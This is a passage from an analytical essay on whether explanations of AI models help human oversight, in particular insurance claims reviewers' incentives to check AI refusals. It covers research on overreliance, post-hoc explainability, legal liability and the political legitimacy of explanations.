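An explanation given to the operator may do more than one given to the insurer, but its first effect is on what the operator knows. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, and they treat knowledge and motive as separate conditions. Someone with enough power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result but can still be a bad overseer, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

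The paper then lists 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and marks which conditions each one affects. Making a system understandable affects only the overseer's knowledge, while training, motivation, job design and accountability also affect the overseer's intentions. A claims reviewer who understands the model perfectly but is paid a bonus for speed would therefore know enough to catch errors and have a reason not to look for them.

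The list is a framework rather than a set of measurements, and the things it separates may overlap. For example, a reviewer who learns that the model ignores handwritten notes may start to think checking is worthwhile. An explanation could also correct a mistaken belief about how often the model errs, but so could a statement of the error rate, which is easier to verify.

In an experiment where people oversaw a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. If an insurer's reviewers react the same way, they may feel neither informed nor responsible when the insurer explains its model but punishes every override.

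### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A more serious objection to the third premise is that explanations can make careful reading easier. If an explanation cuts the effort of checking a recommendation from the equivalent of $5 to $1, the penalty needed to induce careful reading falls from $1,000 to $200, which would help more than most changes to a pay scheme.

For years, experiments generally found that people who saw an AI system's explanations accepted its wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answers, and sometimes more often. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that the tasks in these experiments explained the result. For instance, to check an AI system's estimate of the calories in a meal, a person had to add up estimates for the ingredients, which was about as much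 work as guessing the total unaided. A rational person might do neither and accept the system's answer unchecked.

Five studies tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, and a simulated AI system suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the suggested path highlighted, and it went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

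Without highlighting, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, as expected if they were avoiding effort. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which were the hardest to solve unaided. In further studies, explanations that were easier to follow helped more. In the fourth study, with 114 people, paying more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

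The highlighted path was an unusually good explanation, because anyone could trace it and see whether it crossed a wall. Few refusals of insurance claims are so easy to check. The researchers had simulated the AI system and drawn the paths themselves, so the path was closer to a worked solution than to an account of how a model works. An insurer could similarly show the policy clause and the page of the medical report that a refusal is based on, however the model reached it.

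Later research is mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews the conflicting experiments and argues that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer, which is not easy in most tasks. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made them rely more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on its wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

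An explanation can therefore make checking both cheaper and worse. Suppose it cuts the effort cost of a careful review from $5 to $1, but is so convincing that careful reviewers catch 55% of errors instead of 80%. The reviewer saves $4 a file, but if 2% of files contain an error and each missed error costs $2,000, the insurer and its claimants lose $10 a file. To find out which kind of explanation it has bought, the insurer needs to time its reviewers and count the planted errors they catch with and without the explanation. It can do this without understanding the explanation itself.

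### Finding where a model fails

Explanations of the model could also help the insurer choose which errors to plant and where to inspect. They might suggest kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant. For example, if the model appears to give little weight to handwritten pages, the insurer can plant an error that only a handwritten page reveals.

An explanation that shows where the errors are could save the insurer a lot of money. At an error rate of 0.5%, finding ten errors by reopening random files costs about $50,000, as in the earlier example. Suppose a tenth of the files have handwritten pages, and those files contain nine-tenths of the errors. Their error rate is then 4.5%, so finding ten errors takes about 222 files and costs $5,600. If the explanation points to the wrong files, the insurer wastes most of that $5,600 and has to start again. Checking those files first still saves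 money on average if the explanation is right more than about one time in nine.

Explanations may not meet even that standard. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reviews the evidence about *post-hoc* methods, which produce an explanation after a model has given its answer. Many of them give unstable results. Some of the most popular, which score how much each input contributed to the answer, can provably do no better than random guessing for inferring how a neural network behaves. Methods designed for a particular task can do much better.

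Oh defends these methods as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test, and an insurer could use them the same way. It would treat "the model ignores handwriting" as a guess and reopen a few hundred handwritten files to check it. The insurer might have reached the same guess with less work from its own records, since reviewers' overrides and successful appeals already show which kinds of claim go wrong. An explanation has an advantage over those records just after a model update, when few overrides or appeals have accumulated. The third premise needs the word "almost" for this case, because an account of the model can improve the tests on which rewards and penalties depend.

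### Explanations as evidence of fault

Courts set incentives too, and a court deciding whether a radiologist or a developer is liable for a missed tumour may want to know why the software missed it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined what American law requires of an explanation. Usually, an explanation must give the main factors in a decision, show whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or show why two similar cases came out differently. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that experts can usually answer these questions by varying the inputs, without examining the model's internal workings. For example, they can test whether a lender's software uses race by changing the applicant's race and checking whether the result changes.

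A court needs an explanation more under negligence than under strict liability, where the reasons for a decision are irrelevant. Statistics can show that a system is biased or unsafe overall, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that statistics cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, expects that an expert witness could use explanations to give a court a general sense of a system, but that explanations would rarely prove that the system caused a specific harm. Developers have no agreed standard for when to use which explanation method, so a lawyer would struggle to show that a developer was careless because it used the wrong one, or none. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence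 such as documentation and logs. In Bryson's terms, documentation and logs are accounts of human actions and of inputs and outputs.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that post-hoc explanations could lead people to blame the wrong party. People tend to blame agents that seem to have acted for bad reasons. A system that appears to give its reasons may look like such an agent, and people may then overlook the company that built it. Explanations can also make the people subject to a decision seem to have more control than they do. If software tells a rejected applicant that more collateral would have secured the loan, the rejection may seem to be the applicant's fault. Developers decide what the explanations contain, so they could exploit both effects.

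Lima and colleagues base this argument on research into how people assign blame, and did not test it on real explanations. A judge can also hold a developer liable whatever the public thinks. If Lima and colleagues are right, though, developers would have less reason to make their systems reliable, which matters most where operators can do little. They mention that operators may absorb blame in the same way, because operators are closest to the harmful decision. They do not reject explanations altogether, but they prefer models that people can understand from the start, and want companies to keep records of the whole process, beginning with the decision to commission a system.

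### Asking the operator for reasons

Lawyers value explanations partly for their effect on the person who must give them. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that a duty to give reasons restrains officials' judgement by slowing them down, exposing them to review and making them think about their reputation. These pressures do not act on a machine, so generating an explanation does not improve its decision. The explanation can still be very effective at making the decision look authoritative, even when it is wrong.

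The same reasoning suggests that an insurer should ask its reviewers to write down why a refusal is correct. Reviewers would then have to do some reading first, and the inspector could examine their reasons later. But if an AI system provides an explanation, a careless reviewer can copy it, so the written reasons may no longer show that the reviewer did the reading.

In the earlier example of random checks, 80% of careless reviews failed inspection, and a penalty of about $143 was enough. If careless reviewers can paraphrase the explanation, perhaps only 30% of their reviews will fail, and the penalty then has to exceed $500. The insurer could avoid the higher penalty by hiding the explanation until the reviewer has written something. Sterz and colleagues discuss a stricter version, in which overseers see the AI system's output only after making their own decision.

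A duty to give reasons can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The insurer should therefore require reasons for confirmed refusals as well, so that agreeing with the model is not less work than overriding it.

### Contesting decisions and legitimate power

Claimants also need reasons, because they can hardly challenge a refusal they do not understand. Under US rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. In 2022 the consumer finance regulator added that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its software is too complicated to explain. O'Shaughnessy reports that lawmakers wanted the notices to help people correct errors and to discourage discrimination, although some analysts doubt that they are much use to consumers.

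Better explanations of decisions could improve reviewers' incentives by exposing more of the errors they miss. In the claims example, if only one missed error in ten surfaces, the penalty has to exceed $5,000. If clearer refusal letters persuade more claimants to appeal and one in five surfaces, the penalty only has to exceed $2,500. The letters would have to name the policy clause and the evidence behind the refusal. A description of the model's internal calculations would probably not help many claimants write an appeal.

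Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that governments and companies that use AI systems to exercise power over people owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, and not only to the person whom a decision affects. He holds that even power that produces good results threatens freedom and equality unless those who hold it follow proper procedures and have a right to it. Members of the community must be able to tell whether both conditions hold, and for that they need an explanation of how decisions are made.

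Lazar mostly asks about procedure: which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, and which people made the decisions on whose authority. For example, Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme, sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. An explanation of its decisions showed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. But Lazar also wants to know whether a system responds to the right features and whether a tiny change in the data would reverse its answer. Answering those questions requires looking further inside the model than Bryson's bank audit does.

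Many people would prefer a medical treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that patients can accept an unexplained treatment because trials can verify it, they have reason to trust their doctors, and they and their doctors want the same result. A claimant and an insurer want different results, so by this reasoning the insurer owes more explanation than the hospital. It is unclear how much more, because Lazar holds private companies to the full standard only when they govern on the public's behalf.

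Even if all of this is right, accounts of a model's workings may contribute little to the design of incentives. Lazar asks whether the insurer may use its power in this way, which is a separate question from why a reviewer would open a file. If the insurer published a complete account of its model, a reviewer on a flat salary would still gain nothing more by reading carefully. The duty to explain also concerns reviewers, however. An insurer that tells the public that a person considers every refusal is describing how it exercises its power, and only evidence of what its reviewers do can show whether that description is true.
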